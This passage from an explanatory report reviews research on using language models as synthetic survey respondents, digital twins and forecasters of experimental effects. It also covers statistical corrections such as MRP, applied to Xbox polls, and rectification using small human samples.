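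The human data also introduced errors. Assigning political traits to people in the census records missed the real distributions of those traits by about 3.6 points. Morris and colleagues subtract this from the overall error of 6.6 points and attribute the remaining 3 to the language model. Errors don't add up so neatly, but the model clearly didn't cause all of the error. Adding agents corrected neither source of error, and going from 500 to 5,000 only reduced the total error from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

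Accurate totals can also hide large errors. The average error was 13.8 points among Democrats and 11.7 among Republicans, because the model's estimates for both parties were too close to an even split. Suppose that 5% of Democrats and 88% of Republicans approve of a president, but the model estimates 17% and 76%. If the parties are the same size, the total is 46.5% either way, so someone who checked only the total would miss the 12-point error in each party.

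### Results by topic

*Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026) covered a much wider range of questions. In December 2025, Verasight invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions, put them to 2,000 American adults, and had GPT-5.2 answer as a persona of each adult. On 52 questions that allowed a single answer, the MAE was 14.5 points. These questions had about six options on average, so roughly 43% of the synthetic respondents would have had to change their answers to match the human results. Politics had the lowest error of the six topics, at 12.1 points, and health care the highest, at 23.4.

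One of the best results was an error of only 3.8 points on a survey question about whether people would like to visit "Trump Land", a theme park that doesn't exist. The model could not have been recalling a poll about it, but each persona included the person's 2024 vote, which makes the answer easy to guess. The error was 33 points on whether employers respect online degrees as much as traditional ones, and 30 on whether people had received inadequate medical care. A persona gives little basis for guessing either answer, and a synthetic respondent has no experience of medical care to draw on.

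The Verasight results suggest that the models rely more on political identity than on memorized polls to produce answers. This makes synthetic answers most reliable on questions where party loyalty already predicts the answer.

The synthetic respondents did so badly on multiple-answer questions that Morris and Leff left those questions out of the averages. The synthetic respondents never chose 24 of the 77 options, including one that 40% of real people had selected.

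### Candidate favorability in 2024

Memory and party loyalty should both have helped the models in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), by Parikh, Cen and Podimata. The study compared daily answers from nine model set-ups during the 2024 presidential campaign with five polls by major organisations. The prompts had no personas and asked what percentage of voters would have a favorable opinion of each candidate.

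All nine set-ups overestimated Kamala Harris's favorability, by 10 to 40 points. The polls showed opinion of her almost evenly divided, but the median estimate was about 60% favorable, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo both gave figures above 80%. For Trump, the estimates were mostly off by 5 to 10 points, and whether they were too high or too low depended on the poll.

Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models' training data contained far more about Trump, who had dominated politics for a decade, than about Harris, who became the candidate only that summer. This fits the memory explanation but is a conjecture. Pollsters had also asked about Harris throughout her vice-presidency, so the training data probably included polls about her that the models could reproduce.

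The study also shows that models' answers can stay fixed over time. Many models repeated their figure for Harris for days at a time, and GPT-4o gave the same figure for Trump's favorability throughout the campaign, when a working poll would be expected to show some change.

### Whether live news and newer models will close the gap

These problems may be temporary. Access to current news would give a model up-to-date information about Venezuela, and newer models might estimate people's opinions more accurately.

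So far, giving models access to current news has not reliably improved their estimates. In the 2024 study, set-ups with internet access were not consistently more accurate about Harris than those without. One of the two least biased set-ups had access, but its offline version refused to answer, so we can't tell whether access helped. When Morris and colleagues put current news into the prompt, most estimates got worse. The synthetic respondents' answers all moved towards the prompt's summary of national opinion, as if it were an instruction, which removed the differences between them.

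A more basic difficulty is that news reports tell a model mainly what is getting attention, unless they include a poll on the question, in which case a pollster has already measured opinion. A model reading about the FDP in the last week before the 2013 election would have found plenty of coverage but still had to guess how many people would vote for the party.

One use of outside information did reduce errors, especially on recent events. Morris and colleagues had the model research each question and estimate the national result directly, then moved the synthetic respondents' answers halfway towards that estimate. They point out that the adjusted answers combine simulated people with a forecast, so their accuracy is not evidence that the simulated people are realistic.

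The evidence that newer models do better is somewhat stronger. On highly partisan questions, the June 2026 system had about 60% less error than Verasight's first attempt, which used GPT-4o-mini. But the researchers had also rebuilt the rest of the system, and the largest gain they identified came from having the model reason step by step about each persona, which cut the overall error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. GPT-5.4 did no better overall than its smaller version, and combining GPT with Claude left the error essentially unchanged, so the two model families probably share the same biases. An earlier Verasight study switched to GPT-5 and gave the model more information about each person, which improved the estimates on some questions and worsened them on others.

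A future model might still predict opinion accurately without measuring it. Better reasoning could improve its guesses about questions nobody has asked before, but a later training date would only change which events are new to it. Morris and colleagues think that fine-tuning on survey data might reduce the remaining error, but for a new event somebody would have to run that survey first.

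## Stand-ins in social science: averages, individuals and treatment effects

Pollsters mostly want totals, such as the share of voters who approve of a policy. Social scientists also study who holds an opinion, which opinions go together and what changes people's minds. A synthetic sample can therefore aim at four different targets:

- the average answer in a population
- the spread of the answers and the relationships among them
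- the answer of one particular person
- the effect of an experimental treatment, which is the difference between people whom the experimenter randomly assigned to receive something (a message, a payment, a training course) and people who did not receive it

A sample can hit one target and miss the others. Suppose four people rate a policy on a scale from 0 to 10:

| | Person A | Person B | Person C | Person D | Average |
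|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Synthetic sample 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Synthetic sample 2 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Synthetic sample 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 6 |

Sample 1 has the right average but no spread. Sample 2 has the right average and spread, but every person's rating is wrong. Every rating in sample 3 is two points too high, yet the sample could still give exactly the right treatment effect in an experiment. For example, if a leaflet raised every rating by half a point, both among real people and in sample 3, the estimated effect would be exact.

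### Averages without the spread

Bisbee and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early test of the first two targets. They gave ChatGPT the traits of 7,530 respondents to the American National Election Studies of 2016 and 2020, and asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how warmly each would feel towards groups such as Muslims or Republicans. Every synthetic average came within one standard deviation of the human average. That is a lenient test, because a standard deviation here is roughly 20 points, but ChatGPT also ranked the groups mostly in the right order.

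The other results were worse. The synthetic answers varied too little, especially about racial and religious groups. Bisbee and colleagues also ran regressions, which estimate how much an answer changes with one trait when the others stay the same. In the synthetic data, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly from the human ones, and about a third of those had the opposite sign. So roughly 15% of all the coefficients would have led a researcher to the opposite conclusion from the human data. When the team ran the same prompt again three months later, the distribution of answers had changed because OpenAI had updated the model.

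Too little spread also makes synthetic data unreliable for planning real studies, one of the more modest uses proposed for it. The number of people a study needs is proportional to (standard deviation ÷ effect)². Bisbee and colleagues imagined a study of whether partisans' preference for their own side had grown since 2012. The human data showed a change of 7.8 points with a standard deviation of 31.4, and ChatGPT's showed 12.5 points with a standard deviation of 16.1. For a 99% chance of detecting the change, the study would need about 300 people based on the human figures and 33 based on ChatGPT's.

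This was a 2023 model, but the problem has lasted. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the project that built digital twins of 1,052 Americans, each from a two-hour interview. The paper was rewritten in November 2026 around a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and compares twins built from demographics alone with twins built from both the interview and a long survey.

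| | People | Demographics only | Interview and survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error in a question's average, in standard deviations | 0 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 1 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Average correlation between two questions, ignoring sign | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Average correlation between an attitude and ideology, ignoring sign | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

The demographic twins are far more consistent than people. A political scientist who used them to study polarisation would find attitudes more than twice as closely tied to ideology as they really are. Richer data removed about half of each distortion. Newer models don't reliably help, since Park and colleagues found little loss of spread in the older GPT-4o with the same kind of demographic prompt.

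Part of the missing spread comes from predicting each individual as accurately as possible. Suppose 60% of people with certain traits support a policy. A model that always answers "support" for them is right 60% of the time, but its sample is unanimous. If it instead answers "support" at random 60% of the time, it gets the total right but matches individuals only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Whoever builds the sample therefore has to choose between matching individuals and matching the group. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, found the same loss of spread in a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees. Its predictions had 72% of the real spread, less than those of two of the three language models they tested.

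Training on surveys can improve estimates of how groups answer. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a small model that runs on a laptop and adjusts a conventional statistical estimate. The model's error, measured as the share of answers that would have to change to match the real distribution, was 4.5% on questions held out of training, compared with 5.1% for a statistical model and 5.6% for giving every group the national figure. This is better than Ratto's result, in which leading models did worse than a survey-wide average. But the held-out questions came from families of surveys that the model had trained on. On new questions its error was 4.7%, while two comparison systems that run on a provider's servers had errors of 3.7% and 3.3%.

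### Individuals and normalised accuracy

The figure that did most to popularise digital twins is the 85% from the first version of Park and colleagues' work. It is a normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = (twin's agreement with the person) ÷ (person's agreement with themselves later)

People don't always repeat their own answers, so it would be unfair to expect a twin to match all of them. If a twin matches 69% of a person's answers and the person repeats 81% of their own answers two weeks later, the normalised accuracy is 0.69 ÷ 0.81 = 0.85.

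Much of the 85% can be achieved without knowing anything about the person, so it doesn't mean that only 15% of the person is missing from the copy. The table shows the 2026 results on 150 questions from the General Social Survey. The last column shows where each method falls on a scale from 0%, the accuracy of always guessing the sample's most common answer, to 100%, the person's own consistency.

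| | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.44 | |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Twin from demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Twin from interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Twin from interview and survey | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 | 100% |

Predicting the same answers for every person gives a normalised accuracy of 0.75. A demographic twin, the kind used in most silicon sampling, barely improves on that. Chen and colleagues point out that well-known benchmarks compare models only with human answers and not with a simpler predictor, so their scores can't show whether simulation predicts any better than a simpler method.

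Normalised accuracy can also exceed 1, because a twin can match a person's answers more often than the person repeats them. Someone who answers yes 80% of the time will give the same answer twice 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A twin that always answers yes will be right 80% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 0.80/0.68 = 1.18.

Still, interviews help a lot. They close half of the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and the consistency with which people repeat their own answers, and adding a survey raises this to two thirds. After removing 27 questions that overlapped with the interview, the researchers estimate that an interview states the answer to only about one in ten of the remaining questions and gives some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten more. Even with 80% of the interview deleted at random, accuracy fell only to 67.1%.

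A decision-tree method that used demographics and the person's other survey answers, without a language model, scored 72.6%, about the same as the best of these twins. However, it had to learn from other people's answers to the questions it was predicting. The twins didn't need those answers, which gives the language model an advantage on questions nobody has asked before.

The twins failed to predict behaviour when money was at stake. In five economic games, in which participants decided how much to share with or entrust to others, all the twins had errors of 0.27 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everyone gives an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. On average, the twins came closer than people did to the choices that earn the most money, and interviews did not change this.

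Three members of the team have founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of people. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, and they now publish several comparisons that make their headline figure less impressive.

### Twins on unfamiliar questions

Many researchers would like to build a twin once and then ask it about anything. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* with people from the Twin-2K-500 data set, who had each already answered over 500 questions. The team gave these people and their twins the same questions in 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and preregistered all 164 outcomes.

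Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. The correlation measures whether people who give higher answers have twins who also give higher answers.

| What the model had about each person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
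| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Using hundreds of answers per person instead of 14 demographic traits improved accuracy by 0.002, which is within the range of chance. The extra answers did improve the correlation, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people.

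Correlation can improve without accuracy improving, because it measures whether the twins' answers rise and fall with people's real answers, not how close they are. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics answer 2 and 4. Their demographic twins might answer 3 and 3, and their full twins 3 and 5. Every twin is one point off, but only the full twins show which person gave the higher answer. This would help a company choose whom to send an offer, but it wouldn't help a researcher who wants to know how people feel.

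The averages weren't good either. They missed by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues calculate is about as accurate as asking ten real people. The team identified five distortions:

- Insufficient individuation: the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the people.
- Stereotyping: full twins gave answers much closer to those of demographic twins than to those of their own humans.
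- Representation bias: twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.
- Ideological bias: twins trusted other people more than the humans did, and were more accepting of hiring by algorithm and of targeted advertising.
- Hyper-rationality: twins knew facts that their humans did not and made fewer of the usual errors of judgement.

These results look much worse than those of Park and colleagues, and several differences could explain why. Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1, an older model, although switching to others, including Gemini 3 Pro, never raised the correlation above 0.232. The two teams also gave their twins different information. Park and colleagues' combined twins overcame the first distortion, since their answers matched those of their own humans on 73% of questions and those of a model with no personal information on 64%. But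 they were predicting General Social Survey answers partly from other answers to the same survey. Both teams still found hyper-rationality in their twins, Park and colleagues in the economic games and Peng and colleagues in questions that tested knowledge and judgement.

Some of the apparent gap also comes from how researchers calculate correlations. The first version of Park and colleagues' work reported high correlations across questions for each person, whereas Peng and colleagues calculated theirs across people for each question. Nearly everybody says that family matters to them and few people enjoy paying tax, so a twin that reflects only these shared attitudes will correlate well across questions without distinguishing one person from another.

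The test by Ku and colleagues falls between these two in difficulty. It used a telephone survey of 1,206 people conducted after Taiwan's January 2024 elections. Each model received a person's demographics and answers to 28 questions, then predicted that person's answers to 14 others on related subjects.

| | Exact answers predicted |
|---|---|
| Most common answer | 46.6% |
| Regression on demographics | 47.0% |
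| Best language model (Qwen3.5) | 52.1% |
| Random forest, trained on other respondents | 58.3% |

Ku and colleagues emphasise that the best model reached roughly 90% of the random forest's accuracy without any training on the survey. But giving everyone the most common answer would score 46.6%, which is already 80% of the forest's accuracy, and the models could have done this because their prompts included the population's distribution of answers to each question. The best model's gain over that baseline was just under half of the forest's. That is a real achievement for a fairly small model with no examples to learn from, but a researcher who already has this much human data can train the forest.

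The models did best on questions tied to party, as in Verasight's American tests, and worst on the central issue of Taiwanese politics, whether the island should move towards independence or unification with China. On that question they predicted 23% of answers correctly on average, compared with 56% for the forest. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training made the models hedge, but hedging should pull answers towards the middle, and two of the three models spread their answers more widely than real people did. The models may instead have been wrong about who holds which view.

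### Treatment effects

Language models have done best at predicting the results of experiments. *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) covers 70 survey experiments on representative American samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The researchers asked GPT-4 to answer as a range of Americans who had read one version or another of the experimental text. They then estimated each effect as they would with people, by subtracting the average answer in one condition from the average in the other.

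The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human forecasters. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects. Correlations were also high for studies not published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff, so the model can't have relied mainly on having read the results. In a second set of 15 megastudies (large experiments that test many treatments at once), correlations were lower but still comparable to those of pooled experts.

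It may seem odd that a model can predict the effect of a message when it can't predict opinion without one. But a difference can be easier to predict than a level, because errors that affect both conditions equally cancel out. If the model's estimates have a typical error of *s* in each condition, and the two errors have a correlation of *r*, the typical error in the difference is

*s* × √(2(1 − *r*))

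If *s* is 10 points and the errors are almost identical (*r* = 0.98), the difference is off by only 2 points. If *r* is 0.5, it is off by 10 points, so taking the difference has not reduced the error.

A high *r* is easier to get in survey experiments, because the personas and the question are the same in both conditions and the model reads the same text that participants read. Tweets lacked this advantage, and their bias changed along with the opinions researchers wanted to measure. During the 2013 German campaign, the Greens' share of hashtag mentions rose while their support fell, because the news that changed people's opinions also changed how much they tweeted.

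Effects in social science are often small, so even a 2-point error can matter. Errors also cancel less reliably in finer comparisons. Cui and colleagues, cited in *The AI interviewer*, reran 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where a treatment's effect depends on something else, such as who receives it.

### The right order and the wrong size

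Ashokkumar and colleagues also found that GPT-4 systematically overestimated effects. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wrote a commentary on the paper, says the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones.

A correlation can't detect this, because it stays the same when every prediction is multiplied by the same positive number. Suppose four messages change opinion by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and a model predicts 2, 4, 6 and 8. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the MAE is 2.5 points. Predicting that no message has any effect also gives an MAE of 2.5 points, so the model's skill against that baseline is zero. A campaign could use the model to choose the best message, but not to decide whether any of them is worth the cost, because the model doubles every effect.

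The inflation was much larger in Park and colleagues' tests. Participants and their twins took part in the same five experiments, and the researchers measured effects as the difference between conditions divided by the standard deviation. Effects for twins from interviews and surveys correlated with the real ones at 0.92, but the median effect was 4.9 times too large. For demographic twins, it was 8.2 times too large. In one experiment, people showed no significant effect, but the demographic twins showed a significant positive one and the survey twins a significant negative one.

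The effects are too large partly because the synthetic responses vary too little, and dividing by a standard deviation that is too small inflates the effect. The sample a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a team that planned an experiment around an effect 4.9 times too large would recruit about a twenty-fourth of the people it needed.

The correlation of 0.92 also comes from only five experiments, and a single experiment can greatly change a correlation based on so few. The first version of the paper reported 0.98 for GPT-4o, but a script had divided by the wrong quantity in one experiment, which made its effect about 23 times too large. The corrected correlation is 0.68, with a 95% interval from −0.50 to 0.98. Ashokkumar and colleagues' correlations deserve far more weight because they are based on hundreds of effects.

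The inflation factor is about 2 in one collection of experiments and about 5 to 8 in another, with different models and prompts, so researchers can't know what number to divide by in a new experiment without some human results.

### Forecasts of registered trials

A model can also forecast an effect directly, without simulating anybody. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave six models the plans economists had registered before running their studies, nearly all of which were randomised trials. A typical question was how many percentage points a treatment would add to the probability that a shop visitor buys something. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, and Vivalt scored each model only on papers that came out after its stated training cut-off.

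The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026. The table gives its errors in standard deviations of the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, 0.05 standard deviations is 2.5 percentage points.

| | Median error | Mean error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |

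The forecasts' skill against this baseline was 0.20 on mean error and about 0.39 on squared error. The forecasts were also nearly the right size, as the line of best fit between forecasts and results had a slope of 0.86 to 0.90 for the three newest models, where 1 would be ideal.

The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also useful. Vivalt asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models the range did so 75% to 83% of the time. Errors tended to be larger when the ranges were wider. A silicon sample's margin of error is not related to its real accuracy in this way.

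Both main baselines, this average and a forecast of no effect, are easy to beat. An economist who knew the earlier trials of a similar programme would probably beat them too, but the main comparison includes no human forecasters. Vivalt also compares the errors with those from predicting a study's result using earlier studies of the same intervention. Those errors had a median of 0.093, but they come from a different and older set of trials.

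### Which Twitter failures this evidence escapes

The successful Twitter studies were nearly all back-casts, and Vivalt's test largely avoids that weakness. The models had no web access, and Vivalt asked them to report any results they recalled. They reported none for the papers in the sample, but did for some papers that Vivalt had already excluded because earlier results were public. If a few results did leak, the forecasts for those papers should be among the best. Removing up to half of the papers, starting with those forecast best, still left every model ahead of the average of the remaining papers.

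Leakage remains a danger with famous experiments. Peng and colleagues' twins showed a strong default effect (a tendency to stick with whatever option is already selected) in a classic version of the experiment, but not in a new one. A researcher who tested only the classic version would have concluded that twins share this human habit. Park and colleagues' five experiments were all in print by 2017, so a 2026 model's training data could include accounts of them.

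Vivalt's forecasts are also much less sensitive to arbitrary choices than Cummins's silicon samples were. Repeating the same request gave forecasts with an average correlation of 97% with the first set, and two other prompts changed the results little. Vivalt did make many choices in building the sample. The plans yielded 14,103 questions, but only about a tenth entered the main analysis, mostly because the papers did not report a matching result. However, the reviewers who judged the matches could not see the forecasts, so they could not favour questions that the models had answered well.

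As with Twitter, it matters who and what is missing from the data. Vivalt's sample included only trials whose researchers had registered a detailed plan and then released results. Trials that found no effect may be less likely to get that far, which is the file-drawer problem again. Models also tended to do better on longer plans, so they could be less accurate on a vaguely described policy. Ashokkumar and colleagues' main archive is entirely American, and Bickley reports that accuracy was somewhat better for white and Republican participants.

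A good forecast also doesn't make the simulated people realistic. Vivalt's models may have drawn on training text about similar programmes, much as an expert would draw on past reading. That is fine for choosing which programme to test, but it doesn't justify treating 1,000 synthetic answers as 1,000 observations. Ashokkumar and colleagues did simulate respondents, but they validated the difference between conditions, which could be right even if all the answers were wrong by the same amount. According to Bickley, their most accurate predictions came from combining GPT-4's predictions with those of human forecasters.

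## Correcting a biased source with human answers

Human answers can also correct a survey source that is large and cheap but biased. Researchers did this in 2012 with a sample that was no more representative of the electorate than Twitter's users were.

### The Xbox polls of 2012

Xbox users could answer a daily poll during the last 45 days of the 2012 American presidential campaign. In *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues analysed 750,148 interviews with 345,858 people. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of voters, and people under 30 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of voters. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

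The researchers corrected the answers with multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP), which has three steps:

1. Divide the electorate into cells. They used every combination of sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote, which gave 176,256 cells.
2. Estimate support for Barack Obama in each cell. There were only about two respondents per cell, so simple averages would have been useless. A multilevel regression instead estimates how much each trait matters, and relies less on a trait's own data when few respondents have it.
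3. Weight each cell by its share of the electorate. They took the shares from 2008 exit polls of 101,638 voters.

Suppose respondents in one state favour Obama by 10 points more than their other traits would predict. In a simplified version of the model, where states typically differ by 5 points, the estimate for a state with *n* respondents moves by *n*/(*n* + 100) of that gap, which is 2 points with 25 respondents and 9 points with 900.

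On the day before the election, the corrected estimate of Obama's share was 0.6 points from the result. The mean absolute error across the states was 2.5 points. Even for women aged 65 and over, who are not typical Xbox users, the estimate was 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the exit poll.

The researchers made this estimate after the election, but they used the 2008 exit polls so that the method could have run before the vote. A follow-up on the 2016 election makes it less likely that the earlier result was luck. *Non-Representative Surveys* (Konitzer, Corbett-Davies and Rothschild, 2017) reports that one non-representative poll, corrected in a similar way, was at least as accurate as averages of traditional polls and far cheaper.

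### Why tweets were harder to correct

Xbox respondents gave their traits before answering their first poll, so someone who later came to support Obama could not change their recorded party to match. The traits included party and past vote, which predict votes much better than age does. Gayo-Avello could correct his Twitter sample for little besides age. MRP works if Xbox users vote like other people in the same cell. In Meng's identity, this means the correlation between taking part and opinion can be large overall as long as it is near zero within cells.

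Adjusting for party also mattered for tracking changes in opinion. Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) adjusted the Xbox data for party affiliation and found that little of the movement in the polls came from people changing their minds. Much of it came from changes in how willing Democrats and Republicans were to respond.

The Xbox poll also asked people directly how they would vote. Twitter users weren't asked, and correcting for their demographic mix can't make up for that. *Who's Tweeting About the President* (2020) compared tweets about Obama with large surveys and adjusted for demographics. After the adjustment, the two sources gave similar results for his approval over the long term but very different ones in finer detail, and the study concluded that the tweets were not a proxy for approval.

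Beauchamp (2016), in *Predicting and Interpolating State-level Polls using Twitter Textual Data*, combined 1,200 state polls from the 2012 campaign with over 100 million political tweets whose state was known. He used a statistical method to select the features of the text that followed the polls, whereas O'Connor and colleagues had used a ready-made list of positive and negative words. In out-of-sample tests, Beauchamp's measure tracked the polls and to some degree predicted them, and he could extend it to states without polls.

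This is a success for Twitter data, but the method depends on having polls to learn from and inherits their errors. In *Want the most telling presidential polling data?* (2016), Beauchamp hoped to extend it to subjects that pollsters rarely or never ask about, such as city services. A few polls might be enough for a rarely polled subject, but the method has nothing to learn from if nobody has polled the subject at all.

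### Rectification

MRP estimates the opinion in each cell from human answers. Post-stratifying synthetic answers, as the 2026 House study did, leaves the model's own errors in place. Rectification uses a small human sample to estimate those errors and remove them:

1. Have the model answer as each of a very large number of personas drawn from the population. Suppose 60% support a policy.
2. Ask a random sample of 500 real people the same question. Suppose 48% support it.
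3. Have the model answer as each of those 500 people. Suppose it gives 57%.
4. Add the average gap between the human and model answers to the first figure: 60 + (48 − 57) = 51%.

The result is 3 points higher than the 48% from the human sample because the model predicted less support among these 500 people (57%) than in the whole population (60%). That suggests the sample happened to include slightly too many opponents.

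Rectification removes the bias no matter how wrong the model is. Averaged over all possible random samples, the gap in step 4 equals the population's true average minus the model's average, so adding the gap to the model's average gives the true average.

The same is true if every model answer is first multiplied by a weight λ, which lets the researcher rely on the model less. Let σ and τ be the standard deviations of the human and model answers, and let *r* be the correlation between them across people. With unlimited personas, the variance of the estimate is

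(σ² − 2λ*r*στ + λ²τ²) / *n*

This variance is smallest when λ = *r*σ/τ, where it equals σ²(1 − *r*²)/*n*. A human sample alone has a variance of σ²/*n*. Rectification therefore makes *n* people as informative as an effective sample size of *n*/(1 − *r*²). The table shows the effective sample size for 500 people with the best weight and with a weight of 1, assuming that human and model answers have the same spread.

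| Correlation *r* | Best weight | Weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 521 | 313 |
| 0.3 | 549 | 357 |
| 0.5 | 667 | 500 |
| 0.7 | 980 | 833 |
| 0.9 | 2,632 | 2,500 |

A model's answers must have a correlation of about 0.71 with human answers to double the effective size of a human sample. If the correlation is low and the model's weight is not tuned, adding the model makes the estimate less precise than using the human sample alone.

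Rectification depends on how well the model's answers correlate with people's answers, so an accurate average does not help. If a model rates everything exactly two points too high, the correlation is 1 and rectification would make it perfect. Predicting the correct average for everybody adds nothing, because those answers do not distinguish one person from another.

Existing models make this distinction poorly. Peng and colleagues' digital twins achieved a correlation of 0.197, which would make a survey of 500 people about as precise as one of 520.

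The prediction can also come from a conventional statistical model. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) compared four language models with four conventional models trained on human answers. The conventional models predicted individuals better on all three outcomes, so they would also give a larger gain from rectification. However, they need human answers to the same question for training, and researchers must keep those separate from the answers used for the correction.

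### What 100 human answers add

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested rectification on three survey questions. One was how many calories people had eaten the day before. The other two, from Pew Research Center's panel, were whether people live better than their parents did and how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. The tests used GPT-4o mini and three small open-weight models, with 100 human answers for each correction.

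In the table, the error is the gap between the estimate and the true average, as a percentage of the true average. All figures are averages over the three questions. (For the first and last rows, the paper prints slightly lower average gains than its own figures for each question imply.)

| Source of the synthetic answers | Error before | Error after | Gain in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
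| Demographics in the prompt | 55.6% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Persona written from past answers | 50.8% | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| Fine-tuning on earlier rounds of the survey | 34.7% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Fine-tuning on other surveys | 86.2% | 3.5% | 1.6% |

Most of the large fall in error comes from the 100 people's answers. The average tuned weight on the model was 0.15 for calories, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the corrected estimates were mostly human averages. The last column shows that the model added the equivalent of two to seven extra people. The best single result, 14% for calories, implies a correlation of only about 0.35. With the weight fixed at 1, all four methods lost precision, and 100 people counted as fewer than 70.

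Adjusting for party alone might have done better than using a language model. Party had a correlation of 0.51 with answers to the Supreme Court question, so by the formula above, adjusting for it could have made 100 people count as up to 135. The largest gain from a language model on that question was under 3%.

The models were small and old, and a better one might achieve higher correlations. Krsteski and colleagues also give advice on how to divide a fixed number of human answers between fine-tuning and correction. With 1,000 answers on calories, the error was lowest when they used 20% for fine-tuning and 80% for correction.

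A correction that improves the overall estimate can make the estimate for one group worse. Applying a single correction to all the calorie estimates reduced the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but raised the error for women from 4.6% to 7.3%, because the two groups needed different corrections. A researcher who wants accurate figures for women needs enough women in the human sample to calculate a separate correction for them.

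### Reading votes from X users' posts

Cerina and Duch combine the two fields by having a language model read the posts of real users of X (formerly Twitter). The model estimates each user's traits and vote as if the user had filled in a survey, and MRP then weights the results to the population. Each user counts once, so frequent posters no longer carry extra weight. The model also supplies the user traits that earlier researchers lacked.

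In *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, Cerina and Duch (2025) back-cast the 2020 presidential election, using GPT-3.5 to label users who had mentioned Donald Trump or Joe Biden. Because such users are unrepresentative even within a cell, they added a correction based on national polls. If 60% of the sampled users support a candidate whom the polls put at 50%, the correction divides the odds of support by 1.5 in every cell, so 60% becomes 50% and 90% becomes 86%.

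The table compares errors in the margin between the two main candidates across the states.

| Source | RMSE |
|---|---|
| 4,459 X users, labelled by GPT-3.5 from ten posts each | 6 points |
| 30,154 X users, labelled by GPT-3.5 from about five posts each | 10 points |
| X users labelled by paid workers | 11 points |
| FiveThirtyEight's forecast | 5 points |
| 2016 results shifted by the true national swing | 3 points |

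The larger sample did worse, probably because five posts reveal too little about a person. Cerina and Duch say the best version was on par with the well-known forecaster FiveThirtyEight.

The last row is a harder baseline to beat, but no forecaster could have used it because nobody knew the true swing before the vote. FiveThirtyEight's forecasts leaned 4 points towards the Democrats on average. If a forecaster's estimate of the national swing had been wrong by the same amount, the baseline's error would have been about 5 points. The posts therefore did not clearly improve on past results and national polls.

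GPT-3.5's training also ended after the election, so leakage could have helped it. The researchers doubt that a model labelling one user at a time would produce labels that add up to the known result because of leakage, and they point to a later test that avoids the problem.

*PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025) describes that test, a series of five polls published during the 2024 campaign. The model's training had ended in October 2023. To reach people who seldom discuss politics, Cerina searched for users posting about trending topics as well as the candidates. The final poll, of 1,054 users in late October, gave Trump a 65% chance of winning and correctly predicted the winner in 50 of 51 contests (the states and Washington, DC).

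This is much better evidence than the early Twitter studies offered. Still, getting 50 out of 51 right is less impressive than it sounds, because most states are safe for one party. *Matching-LLM* (Jiang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that averaging each state's 2016 and 2020 results got all but two of the contests right. Cerina's state estimates also had less bias than those of most established pollsters, which is a more telling result.

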